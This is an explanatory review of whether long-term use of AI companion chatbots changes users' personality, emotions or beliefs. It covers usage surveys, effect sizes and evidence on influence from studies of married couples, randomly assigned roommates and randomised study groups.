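# Can long-term interaction with AI companions change users' personality, emotions and beliefs?

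## What could change in a user, and how change is told from selection

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person talks to repeatedly for company or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are companion products, and ChatGPT is a general assistant. But many people confide in ChatGPT, and some Replika users use it for writing help, so a product's label doesn't reliably show how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users" and says some of them have tens of millions of active users.

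Many conversations with AI companions go on for months or years. Researchers want to know whether someone who confides in a chatbot for a year ends up with a somewhat different personality, usual mood or set of beliefs. The main difficulty is that people who start confiding in chatbots already differ from people who don't.

### How many people do this

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before its chatbot experiment began. In the sample, 33% had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% a product designed for companionship.

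Newer surveys give figures from 4% to 31%, and much of the gap comes from what the researchers asked and whom they counted. The 31% comes from the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) and is a share of regular users of language models, not of all adults. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports 27% of US adults who use the internet. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of the people it counted, two thirds had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat.

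Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in *Americans and AI* (2026), and one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed said in February 2026 that they use chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% use them for companionship. The two American surveys are closer than their headline figures suggest, since 20% of Elon's 27% is about 5% of adult internet users. Perhaps a quarter to a third of adults have tried something of the kind, while about one in twenty seeks company from a chatbot, which in the United States is still more than ten million people.

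Many people have used AI companions for much longer than the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Among the users Elon counted, 48% had used them for one to two years and 17% for three or more.

Users differ from the general public. One in five US adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than among older adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion (Slashdot, *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026, citing 404 Media). Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI in general were eleven times more likely than others to have sought companionship or support from it. Surveys disagree about sex differences. The Oxford researchers found that women were more likely than men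 to use chatbots for emotional support, while Elon's broader count includes 30% of men and 24% of women. Elon's amusement item may explain the difference, but nobody has checked.

### Mood, usual emotional level, traits and beliefs

Momentary mood, which psychologists call state affect, changes fastest. About three quarters of the users in the Elon survey said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. These reports are about mood. They don't show whether there is a change in trait affect, the emotional level to which a person usually returns, because someone can feel better after every chat and be no happier overall at the end of the year.

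Personality traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. Most researchers measure five broad traits, called the Big Five: extraversion (how outgoing someone is), agreeableness (how kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (how organised and dependable), neuroticism (how prone to worry and low mood) and openness (how drawn to new ideas and experiences). Beliefs include opinions about politics or health, convictions about oneself, and views on whether the chatbot has feelings.

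Researchers usually measure traits by asking people to describe themselves, so a questionnaire directly captures the self-concept, the picture a person has of their own traits. That picture can change without a change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot tells a shy man every evening how warm and funny he is. After three months he may rate himself as more outgoing, though he still eats lunch alone and his sister notices no difference. If his self-description has moved towards the AI's own trait profile, the shift is a case of self-concept alignment. To tell a new self-description from a new trait, a researcher also needs evidence such as records of behaviour or ratings by people who know the person. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, a study of college students, combined self-ratings with ratings by others. Studies of chatbot users that rely on self-report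 alone can't show whether a trait has changed or only the self-concept.

### Effect size and retest correlation

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. Suppose extraversion scores on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If a treatment raises the average to 3.45, then d = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average person moves from the 50th percentile of the original scores to about the 58th. At d = 0.5, the same person would reach the 69th percentile.

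Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A d of 0.2 is also small in one person's experience. A randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

A retest correlation, r, measures how closely people keep their positions relative to one another when they answer the same questionnaire twice. If everyone's position stays exactly the same, r is 1; if the first score doesn't help predict the second, r is 0. If everyone became friendlier by the same amount, the average would rise but r would still be 1.

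### How much people change anyway

Mood can change a lot within a day, but personality traits barely move. Over a few weeks, Big Five questionnaires typically give retest correlations between .7 and .8. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports .69 to .77 over five to six weeks for the 44-item questionnaire, and cites other work with .76 to .83 over two weeks and .80 to .90 over three months. Personality isn't steadier over three months than over two weeks, so the differences between these figures must come from the samples and questionnaires. Much of the shortfall from 1 must be noise, such as people misreading an item or ticking 4 where they ticked 3 last time.

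With r = .75, that noise gives the difference between one user's two scores a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − .75)), or about 0.71 in the units of d. A real shift of 0.2 in a single user is too small to tell apart from the noise. A researcher can hope to detect it only in the average of a large group, where the errors mostly cancel.

Over one year, *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), an analysis of a long-running German household survey, puts stability above .9. Since that is higher than most questionnaires manage over six weeks, the figure presumably refers to scores from which a statistical model has removed the measurement error. Ordinary scores do worse as the years pass:

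- Over two years, Big Five correlations stayed above .70 in *Leukocyte telomere length and personality*, a health study with a 60-item questionnaire.
- Among the medical students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training*, the average correlation was .68 over the first three years and .56 over all six.
- Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 152 studies and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. They found .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70.

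Correlations over a full decade should be somewhat lower than Roberts and DelVecchio's figures, because they fall as the interval grows. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found that stability follows an inverted U with age, peaking in midlife. So young adults, who use chatbots for support more than older people do, are also at an age when traits shift more on their own. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which pooled many long-term studies, found that narrow traits, the components of the broad five, are less stable than the five themselves.

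Average personality scores change slowly with age. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panel studies with 166,971 participants from four countries. Counting rises and falls alike, the average Big Five score changed from one year of age to the next by between 0.017 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.026 for conscientiousness. That adds up to roughly 0.2 over ten years, so a chatbot that shifted a trait by d = 0.2 in a month would match about a decade of ordinary change in the average. Averages understate how much individuals change a little, because people whose scores rise offset people whose scores fall.

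Personality can change much faster in particular groups. The medical students' agreeableness rose by d = 0.72 in six years, and their conscientiousness fell by 0.25. If they had all been talking to a chatbot during that time, these changes could have been wrongly attributed to it.

People's usual emotional level changes about as fast as their personality traits. Wright and colleagues report changes of 0.017 a year for positive affect and 0.020 for negative affect. Beliefs change at different rates. The importance people attach to religion changed by 0.013 a year, the least of the 32 characteristics for which the study gives standardised changes. Locus of control, a person's belief about how much they control their own life, changed nearly twice as fast. An opinion on a subject someone has never thought about may change within a conversation.

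People are poor judges of how much personality changes. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, respondents rated the Big Five traits among the most stable, but panel data show these traits changing about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. A user's impression that months with a chatbot haven't changed their personality is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't changed.

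### Selection, shared surroundings and influence

Two people may be alike because similar people chose each other (selection), because the same circumstances acted on both (shared surroundings), or because one changed the other (influence). Only influence is an effect of the relationship. Here is an invented example. Mira and Jonas are friends, and both score 4 out of 5 for talkativeness. Any of these histories could lie behind it:

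| What happened | Mira a year ago | Jonas a year ago | Both today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: two talkative people became friends | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared surroundings: both took jobs in the same call centre | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence: Jonas picked up Mira's habits | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A researcher who questions them only today gets 4 and 4 in every row. If she had also questioned them a year ago and found 4 and 2, she would know that they have converged, or become more similar, and that selection can't fully explain their similarity. But she wouldn't know why they converged. Perhaps Jonas took the call-centre job alone, and it would have made him talkative whoever his friends were. To find out, someone has to choose at random who spends the year with Mira. With enough people, those who get a friend like Mira and those who don't will have the same mix of jobs and temperaments, apart from chance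 differences, so a later difference between the groups is due to that friend.

The same explanations can apply when a chatbot takes Mira's place. Outgoing people may select a lively chatbot, or make one themselves. In the Elon survey, 16% of users had customised their chatbot's personality. A chatbot may also adapt to its user, so that the two become more alike without the person changing. And although a chatbot has no workplace, outside events can still create a misleading correlation. A divorce, for example, may make someone lonelier and also leave them with long evenings to fill with chat, so that loneliness and chatbot use rise together without either causing the other.

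Measuring users before and after they start using a companion helps, but the results can still mislead. Many people will turn to a companion during a bad week, and most people feel better a month after a bad week whether or not they use a chatbot. Trait scores can also be unstable at the start of a study. In *Four types of change*, students' positions relative to one another on traits including extraversion and agreeableness shifted more between the first two rounds of measurement than between the last two. Without a comparison group, researchers who measure new users before and after could easily mistake such changes for effects of the app.

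Random assignment deals with both problems, since bad weeks and unsettled scores turn up equally often in every group. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of one model that ranged from cold to very warm, had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks, and measured them daily, weekly and monthly. But the participants did not seek out their chatbot, and people who do might respond differently. Four weeks is also short compared with the year or more that most of Elon's users report.

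Even with random assignment, a small effect can be missed. In *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates*, a study of peer influence in schools, pupils' traits were so stable from 7th to 9th grade that any influence of their classmates became hard to detect statistically.

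## Married couples: do partners grow more alike?

Spouses may talk every day for decades, and they share a home, friends and money worries. If regular contact with one companion changed people's personalities, long marriages would be an obvious place to see it. But people may choose spouses who are already like them, so researchers have to separate how much couples grow alike from how alike they already were when they married.

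### Couples married for different lengths of time

The best-known study of this question is *Is spousal similarity for personality a matter of convergence or selection?* (2010), by the psychologist Mikhila Humbad and colleagues. They used personality questionnaires from 1,296 married couples who had taken part in twin and family studies in Minnesota. The couples had been married for just under 20 years on average, according to Pacific Standard's *Married Couples Don't Grow More Alike Over Time*. Because some marriages were much longer than others, the researchers could check whether couples who had been together longer were more alike.

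Spouses were only slightly alike on most traits. The psychology blog Replication Index gives the median correlation between husband and wife as .11, with every trait below .2 except traditionalism, at .49. A correlation of .11 means that if men score one standard deviation above average on a trait, higher than 84% of men, their wives' average score will be at about the 54th percentile of women. For traditionalism, it will be at about the 69th.

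Humbad and colleagues found that aggression was the only trait on which couples in long marriages were significantly more alike than couples in short ones. They concluded that spouses are similar because people choose partners who are already like them. Matthew McGue, who co-wrote the study, suggested in MinnPost's *Do married people's personalities grow similar as they age together?* (2010) that spouses may come to copy the aggression they live with. That's plausible, since one person's shouting tends to bring on the other's. But a single exception in a long list of traits is weak evidence. If researchers tested ten unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold and marriage affected none of them, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant.

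A more basic problem with comparing marriages of different lengths is that couples who have been married for 40 years chose each other in another period, perhaps by other standards, and didn't divorce. If dissimilar partners divorce more often, those who stay married will be more alike on average even if nobody has changed. The comparison can also hide convergence. If people who married in the 1960s cared less about finding someone similar, they may have grown much more alike since then and still be no more alike than today's newlyweds.

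Comparing couples who have been married for different lengths of time can be misleading. Rammstedt and Schupp (2008), whose results Replication Index summarises, analysed 6,909 couples who had answered a 15-item Big Five questionnaire in 2005 for the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. The correlation between spouses' openness was .26 among those married for less than five years and .47 among those married for more than forty. That looks like convergence, with the correlation rising by about .005 a year.

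### Following the same couples

The German survey repeated its personality questions in 2009, 2013 and 2017. Replication Index followed the 1,860 couples who stayed together and answered all four times. The average correlation between spouses was .18 in the first two waves and .16 in the last two, and no trait showed a steady rise. From the first wave to the last, the correlations changed as follows:

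| Trait | 2005 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .23 | −.06 |
| Openness | .23 | .20 | −.03 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .21 | +.01 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | .11 | −.03 |
| Extraversion | .04 | .03 | −.01 |
| Average | .18 | .16 | −.02 |

Based on the older marriages, the correlation for openness should have risen by about .06 in twelve years, but it fell by .03. Probably either the long-married couples of 2005 had been more alike all along, or the less similar couples of their generation had already separated.

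Even modest convergence would have been visible in these figures. If every spouse had moved a tenth of the way towards their partner's score and nothing else had changed, an average correlation of .18 would have risen to .38 with perfect measurement. If 40% of the variation in scores were noise, which is quite possible with three questions per trait, it would still have risen to about .28.

Selection alone doesn't explain why the couples' similarity held steady, however. People's traits shift over twelve years, and if each spouse had changed independently, the couple should have become less alike. Husbands' and wives' scores in 2005 correlated at .18, but one spouse's 2005 scores and the other's 2017 scores correlated at only .09. If both partners had changed independently, the correlation between their 2017 scores should have been below .09, but it was .16. They may have stayed similar because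 they influenced each other a little, or because the same events affected both.

Replication Index offers a third explanation, that spouses fill in questionnaires in similar ways. Some people describe themselves favourably on every trait, which psychologists call halo bias. In a statistical model that separated this bias from the traits themselves, the correlation between spouses was .71 for the lasting part of halo bias and ranged from −.10 to .14 for the lasting part of the five traits. Much of the apparent similarity in spouses' personalities may therefore be similarity in how they describe themselves, which is part of the self-concept.

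The couples in that analysis had often been together for years by 2005, and they might have converged early on. *Personality trait similarity in recently cohabiting couples* (van Scheppingen, Olaru and Leopold, 2024) followed 1,180 couples from the same German survey for up to 16 years, starting no more than four years after they moved in together. The partners were already similar in every Big Five trait except neuroticism, and they didn't become more similar. Their changes in conscientiousness were correlated, but this didn't bring them closer. If a new baby makes both parents a little more organised, for example, the difference between them can stay the same.

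The researchers also checked whether separations could have distorted the result. Dissimilar couples were generally no more likely to separate, and those who did hadn't grown apart in personality beforehand. The University of Cologne's *Did you know why couples often seem alike in personality?* (2025) points out that the data begin only after the couples have moved in. Before then, dissimilar people may have stopped dating, or partners may have grown more alike in their first months together.

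Gonzaga, Carter and Buckwalter (2010) used personality measures taken before future spouses had met and twice after they married. The partners were already similar before they met, and the average couple didn't become more alike. The couples had met online, where the matching may have brought similar people together, but that can't explain why they didn't converge afterwards.

Some couples may grow more alike even if couples on average do not. *Similarity, convergence, and relationship satisfaction in dating and married couples* (Gonzaga et al., 2007) measured newlyweds' personalities and their emotions as they interacted in a laboratory, and followed them for a year. Couples whose personalities converged tended to be more satisfied with their relationships, and convergence in their emotions statistically accounted for that link. Perhaps partners whose personalities grow more alike also come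 to react to things more alike, and this makes them happier together.

The result could hold even if couples do not converge on average, since some may grow more alike while as many grow less alike. The direction of cause is also unclear. Happy newlyweds may spend more time together and pick up each other's moods, or they may simply begin to describe themselves in the same terms.

None of these studies can rule out that spouses influence each other in ways that make them less alike. A nervous man may make his wife calmer because one of them has to handle stressful tasks, and a talkative woman may make her husband quieter. Such effects would not raise the correlation between spouses.

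### A genetic test in 51,664 couples

In *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023) studied 118 traits in couples from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults. Because researchers can't assign spouses at random, they used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on the fact that people inherit gene variants more or less at random.

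It starts from variants that are known to affect a trait such as height. Suppose women who carry certain variants are 0.10 standard deviations taller than other women, and their husbands are 0.021 standard deviations taller than other husbands. The husbands didn't inherit these variants from their wives, so the wives' height presumably accounts for the difference. Dividing one effect by the other gives the estimated effect of a woman's height on her partner's:

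α = 0.021 / 0.10 = 0.21

For each trait, the researchers combined the ratios from at least five genetic variants, giving more weight to the more precise ratios. Income or upbringing should affect α much less than it affects an ordinary correlation, because parents' circumstances don't determine which of their variants a child inherits.

For height, the genetic estimate was 0.21, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.25 between partners. For systolic blood pressure, the genetic estimate was 0.05 and the correlation was 0.16, so most of that likeness must have other causes, such as similar exercise habits. In the most extreme case, the count of one type of white blood cell correlated at 0.47 between partners although the genetic estimate was zero, perhaps because spouses visited the clinic on the same day and the laboratory handled their samples together. Sjaarda and Kutalik found significant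 effects between partners for 64 of the 118 traits. For 40 traits, the ordinary correlation was larger than the genetic estimate. Across all traits, household income accounted for an average of 29.8% of the correlation between partners.

But α doesn't distinguish between choosing a similar partner and growing more alike. Partners don't change each other's height, but with television watching, another trait in the study, people may choose a partner who likes television or pick up the habit from living together. To separate choice from convergence, the researchers divided the couples into five groups by how long they had lived at the same address and looked for larger effects in the longer-established ones. They did the same by age. No trait showed a significant trend in α.

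A few of the ordinary correlations between partners varied with age or time lived together. Partners who had lived together longer were less alike in body fat and lung function. Older couples were more alike in whether they had given up smoking and whether they took aspirin, with correlations higher by roughly .001 for each year of age.

The paper's title gives convergence a larger role than its results support, and Sjaarda and Kutalik write that they found no strong evidence for it. Like Humbad's, their test is weakened by comparing different couples. It also relies on time at an address, which is only a rough measure of how long a couple has been together. Most of the traits were physical. The results are therefore better evidence that shared circumstances inflate the similarity between partners than evidence about personality change.

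### The claim that spouses' faces converge

The popular claim that old couples come to look alike goes back to a 1987 study of photographs of 12 couples. The psychologist Robert Zajonc and colleagues argued that partners mimic each other's expressions for so long that they develop similar wrinkles. The claim made its way into psychology textbooks, although nobody had replicated the finding.

*Spouses' faces are similar but do not become more similar with time* (Tea-makorn and Kosinski, 2020) repeated the test with 517 couples, using one photograph of each spouse taken within two years of the wedding and another taken 20 to 69 years later. Judges ranked six faces, one of them the spouse's, from most to least similar to the other partner's face. Guessing would give the spouse an average rank of 3.5. The actual average was 2.75 around the time of the wedding and rose by 0.15 over the following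 decades, so the spouses had become slightly less alike. With a facial recognition program, the starting likeness was the same and did not change.

The original study offered a believable mechanism and reported that happier couples converged more, but with only 12 couples it was still weak evidence. Claims that users take on their chatbot's character deserve the same caution when they rest on a good explanation and a small sample.

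### Political attitudes

Partners are much more alike in their politics than in their personalities. In *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, Miculka and Imhoff (2026) asked two samples of couples, mostly from Germany and the UK, about their left–right position and three broad attitudes: conspiracy mentality (a general readiness to believe in secret plots), right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for obedience and traditional norms) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Correlations between partners ranged from .33 to .66, and adjusting for age and education barely reduced them. Traditionalism, the trait on which Humbad's couples were so alike, is close to a political attitude.

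The partners didn't converge. In one sample, 76 of 249 couples answered again after two months, which is too few to show much. In the other, 263 of 312 couples answered again after six months. The researchers had expected newer couples to converge faster but found no sign of that either. Still, six months is a short time for attitudes like these. In the larger follow-up, people's first and second answers correlated at between .79 and .88, so their attitudes had changed little, and the couples had already been together for more than twelve years on average.

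A longer New Zealand study, Hammond and Sibley's *Romantic Partners Are Similar in Their Well-Being and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (2021), used four yearly surveys of 171 couples about politics, religion, the environment, personality and well-being. Nordot reports that people's changes were unconnected with their partners' changes, and that some partners even moved in opposite directions on satisfaction with the economy. Victoria University of Wellington's *New paper by Matt Hammond investigating personal relationships and wellbeing* mentions a few cases of short-term convergence in social and political views. With only 171 couples, a correlation between partners' changes must reach about .15 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed weak influence.

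There is also evidence that partners affect each other's politics. PsyPost's *Long-term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support* describes research that tested whether a change in one partner's support for a party predicted a later change in the other's, and reports that the influence ran both ways. Because one change came before the other, the result is unlikely to be explained by people choosing similar partners, although an outside event such as a scandal or a tax rise could still affect one partner first. Party support also changes more easily in response to events than authoritarianism does. And partners could influence each other for decades without growing more alike if they pulled each other back whenever one's views began to drift.

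### Depressiveness and life satisfaction

Partners' moods rise and fall together over hours and days. In one study in *Intraindividual Variability in Personality Research* (Nguyen, 2024), 138 couples reported their feelings and behaviour 35 times during a week. The study found much more evidence that partners were similar in these momentary states than in their traits. Some of this similarity may be contagion, but partners can also feel the same way because they are reacting to the same event, such as a bad dinner party.

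Research on lasting low mood has given mixed results. Some studies found that wives' depression was followed by depression in their husbands, others found the reverse, and some found no influence at all. *Mechanisms creating homogamy in depressiveness in couples* (Csajbók, Fořt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of Czech adults three times over 13 months. Participants rated how "pessimistic and depressive" they were on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated their partners on the same scale. The two ratings correlated at .30 in the first survey, and partners did not grow more alike overall.

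The researchers then used a statistical model to sort 1,943 people with partners into four groups. In two groups, which together made up 26% of the total, one partner was rated high and the other low, and their ratings slowly converged. At the observed pace, the ratings would take more than six years to meet in one group and at least fourteen and a half in the other. Csajbók and colleagues suggest emotional contagion as a possible cause.

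But regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. Very high or very low scores on a noisy question tend to be closer to the average the next time. All four of the Czech groups fit this pattern. When both partners were rated high, both ratings fell, and when both were rated low, both rose. Partners with opposite ratings would have moved towards each other even if they had never spoken. And because one person supplied both ratings, a change in that person's outlook could also have changed how they rated their partner. Nguyen also found that couples often believed they were more alike than they were.

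The same problem affects a much larger study of life satisfaction. *Don't Drag Me Down* (Stavrova and Chopik, 2023) followed more than 18,000 German couples for up to 37 years. On a scale from 0 to 10, the satisfaction of the partner who was happier at the start fell by about 0.06 points a year, while the other partner's stayed level. Dutch couples showed similar results, including on measures of emotion and self-esteem. Stavrova and Chopik interpret this as a negativity bias, in which the less happy partner has the stronger influence.

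Regression to the mean could produce the same lines. If everyone's satisfaction falls by 0.03 points a year, but people who started high lose another 0.03 and people who started low gain 0.03, then the happier partners fall by 0.06 and the others don't change, even though neither partner influences the other. The effect of noise in a single answer would disappear within a year or two, but the effect of a good spell at work may take many years to fade.

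The fitted lines also cross after about 17 years, and from then on the partners become less alike. This is hard to explain if one spouse is simply drawing the other towards their own level. Researchers could pair each person with a stranger from the survey and sort these pairs in the same way to see how much of the decline is left for marriage to explain.

### Similarity and change by outcome

In the table, r is the correlation between partners. "First measured" means the start of the study, which for many couples was years after they met.

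| Outcome | Similarity when first measured | Change per year | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | r = .18 on average, from .04 (extraversion) to .29 (conscientiousness) | r fell by about .002 | Strong against growing similarity; the longest studies all use one German survey |
| Aggression | r below .2 | Higher in longer marriages; no yearly rate | Weak: one exception among many traits, from a comparison of different couples |
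| Broad political attitudes | r = .33 to .66 | None detected over two and six months | Moderate for short periods, weak for long ones |
| Depressiveness | r = .30, with one person rating both partners | None overall; in dissimilar couples the gap closed by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale | Weak: a single question, and regression to the mean fits the pattern |
| Life satisfaction | r = .47 | Happier partner down 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the other level | Strong that the happier partner declines, weak that the other partner is the cause |
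| Faces | Average rank 2.75, where chance is 3.5 | About 0.003 ranks less alike | Strong against convergence |

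## Roommates, classmates and coworkers: influence between people who did not choose each other

First-year university roommates are a better test of influence than spouses, at least where a housing office pairs them by computer. These roommates are usually strangers when they move in, and they start out no more alike than any two students at the same university. Spouses choose each other, and most couples have lived together for years before researchers first question them.

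Haeffel and Hames (2013), in *Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Can Be Contagious*, checked this with two questionnaires on gloomy ways of thinking. In the first month, roommates' scores were almost uncorrelated (−.04 and −.06), whereas the German spouses' personality scores had correlated at .18 on average. If such roommates are similar later, something that happened after they moved in must explain it.

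Employers also put strangers together, but less randomly. Managers may hire people who resemble the existing team, applicants look for workplaces that suit them, and people who don't fit in tend to leave. Colleagues are therefore probably a little alike from the start, though they have less choice about each other than friends or spouses do.

### Shared surroundings

Randomly assigned roommates still share a room, which can affect them both. Suppose a housing office puts two strangers, Ana and Beth, above a noisy bar. By December both sleep badly and score high on a depression questionnaire. Across hundreds of pairs, some in noisy rooms and some in quiet ones, roommates' December scores will be correlated even if nobody has influenced anybody.

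Researchers can get around this by using Beth's score from the start of the year to predict Ana's score at the end:

Ana in December = a + b × Ana in September + c × Beth in September + chance

If two students begin with the same score, but one gets a roommate who scored a point higher than the other's roommate, they will end up c points apart on average. The bar can't produce this difference, because Beth answered before the noise had worn her down, and gloomy students are no more likely than cheerful ones to draw a noisy room. If researchers instead compare Ana's and Beth's December scores, the bar's noise will affect the result.

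The number c includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany Beth's score. If gloomy students also keep their roommates up at night, for example, c includes the effect of lost sleep. It also leaves out brief influences, such as a bad mood Beth brought home one evening in November.

### Roommates

Psychologists call the passing of feelings from one person to another emotional contagion. Anderson, Keltner and John looked for a slower version of it in *Emotional Convergence Between People Over Time* (2003). They provoked emotions in the laboratory, measured how people responded, and tested the same people again later. One study used dating couples and two used college roommates. In all three, the pairs' emotional responses grew more alike over a year, and the person with less power in the relationship changed more. Pairs with similar responses were also closer and less likely to split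 up.

The researchers set off the emotions themselves, so a bad week for both roommates is unlikely to explain the result. The roommates could still have learned to react in the same way from a year of shared experiences. The result is compatible with the finding that spouses' personalities don't converge, because two people can come to laugh at the same things while one remains much more outgoing than the other.

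The evidence on depression and everyday low mood is less clear. In *Concordance on negative emotion in close relationships*, researchers questioned 153 dating couples three times at six-week intervals and ran a similar study with 170 pairs of roommates. Depressive symptoms and negative mood were typically correlated within pairs at each measurement. But after adjusting for each person's earlier mood and the pair's initial similarity, the researchers found no sign that one person's low mood passed to the other. The roommates were already alike at the first measurement, so some may have chosen each other or already lived together for a while.

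Haeffel and Hames found that a depressive way of thinking may spread more easily than depression itself. Their university requires all first-year students to live on campus and assigns roommates by computer. The 103 pairs in the final sample answered questionnaires within a month of arriving, then again three and six months later. The questionnaires measured brooding, the habit of dwelling on a low mood and what it means, and how people interpret bad events, for example whether they take a failed exam as proof that they are worthless and will go on failing.

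When students lived with a stranger, the roommate's brooding at the start predicted the student's own brooding later, with coefficients of .17 after three months and .16 after six. The coefficients for the student's own starting score were .45 and .38, so the roommate's score was about two fifths as strong a predictor.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval at three months runs from about .03 to .31, so the true influence could be much smaller. For the second questionnaire, c was .01 after three months and .12 after six, and neither was statistically significant. Haeffel and Hames's explanation, that a mental habit such as brooding is easier to change than the content of someone's interpretations, is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results. The sample may also overrepresent roommates who got on well, because the researchers emailed 700 students and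 those who wanted to take part had to copy their roommate into the reply.

Depressive symptoms did not spread between these roommates. A roommate's brooding did predict a student's symptoms six months later, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for changes in the student's own brooding. Haeffel and Hames conclude that students first pick up the habit from their roommates and become more depressed as a result. Students whose brooding had increased in the first three months had nearly twice the depressive symptoms of other students at six months. But only the roommate assignments were random, so an outside event could have caused both the increase in brooding and the depression.

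Eisenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Social Contagion of Mental Health*, ran a larger study that also used roommate assignments. They surveyed students just before the academic year began, when roommates had not yet lived together, and again at its end. They found no significant contagion of overall mental health or of happiness. The evidence for contagion of anxiety and depression was modest, and any effects were small at most. They warn that selection and shared events may have biased earlier studies, which reported that happiness and depression spread readily through social networks.

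Quinn, Canevello and Crocker (2023), in *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes*, followed 245 pairs of previously unacquainted roommates at three American public universities, 87% of them women. In the first weeks, roommates' depressive symptoms were unrelated. By the end of the first semester they were linked, with a coefficient of .12, which was the same at the end of the second. Symptoms were scored from 0 to 60, and the model predicted a score of 16.5 for a student whose roommate scored 27 at the end of the first semester, and 13.7 for one whose roommate scored 4.

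The link depended on how close the roommates had felt at the start of the year. The coefficients for the two semesters were .25 and .22 among closer pairs, and −.03 and .01 among more distant pairs. This would be expected if people catch low moods from those they care about. But close roommates also go to the same parties and have the same friends, so their shared surroundings could explain the pattern too.

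Quinn and colleagues compared roommates' symptoms at the same time, so shared surroundings could have affected the result. The universities also placed students in dormitories partly by interests and academic record, and roommates' admission test scores correlated at .39. As a partial check, one roommate's symptoms in the first weeks can be compared with the other's later symptoms. They correlated at only .09 at the end of the first semester and .01 at the end of the second, neither of which was significant.

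Even so, low correlations don't rule out influence, because people's symptoms change. A student's own starting symptoms correlated at .59 and .49 with their later ones. If a roommate's current symptoms had a real effect of .12, their starting symptoms should be related to the student's later ones at only about these levels:

- First semester: .12 × .59 = .07
- Second semester: .12 × .49 = .06

By the researchers' own calculation, the study could reliably detect only effects of about .13 or more.

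The roommate studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A real effect of about .05 on depressive symptoms would fit all four studies that measured them. It would be too small to detect in samples of 103 or 170 pairs, it lies within the margin of error Quinn and colleagues report, and Eisenberg and colleagues would describe it as small. At that size, a student whose roommate is one standard deviation more depressed than average would move from the 50th percentile of depressive symptoms to the 52nd. Brooding may spread more strongly, but that finding comes from one sample of 103 pairs.

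### Classmates in randomly formed study groups

The strongest evidence that peers can change personality traits comes from a Swiss experiment. In *Peers Affect Personality Development* (Shan and Zölitz, 2023), the researchers offered students in an introductory economics course a place in a study group, and 42% signed up. They randomly assigned these students to groups of four within their degree programme, and repeated the experiment with five successive cohorts. Each group received a voucher for drinks at the university bar, and members solved problem sets together, discussed lectures and met socially.

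Students rated their own traits before they joined a group and again at the end of the semester, just before the exam. The analysis covers 963 of them and uses the equation above, replacing Beth's starting score with the average for the three other group members.

| Trait | Effect of groupmates' trait on the student's own (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.065 | Yes |
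| Competitiveness | 0.057 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.046 | Yes |
| Extraversion | 0.006 | No |
| Agreeableness | −0.007 | No |
| Neuroticism | −0.011 | No |

These figures make the effect look smaller than it is, because they refer to a difference of one standard deviation between group averages, and averages of three people vary less than individuals do. The results are also reported in points, which are easier to interpret. If two students start out equally open and one gets groupmates who are on average a point more open on the seven-point scale, that student ends the semester 0.12 points higher than the other. For conscientiousness, the difference is 0.09 points.

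For groupmates who average one standard deviation above the typical student in openness, the effect is about d = 0.12, but only about 4% of randomly drawn trios average that high. The questionnaires had just three questions for each Big Five trait, and noise in the answers probably makes the influence look smaller than it is. When Shan and Zölitz corrected for this noise, the effect in the table rose from 0.065 to 0.118 for openness and from 0.046 to 0.103 for conscientiousness.

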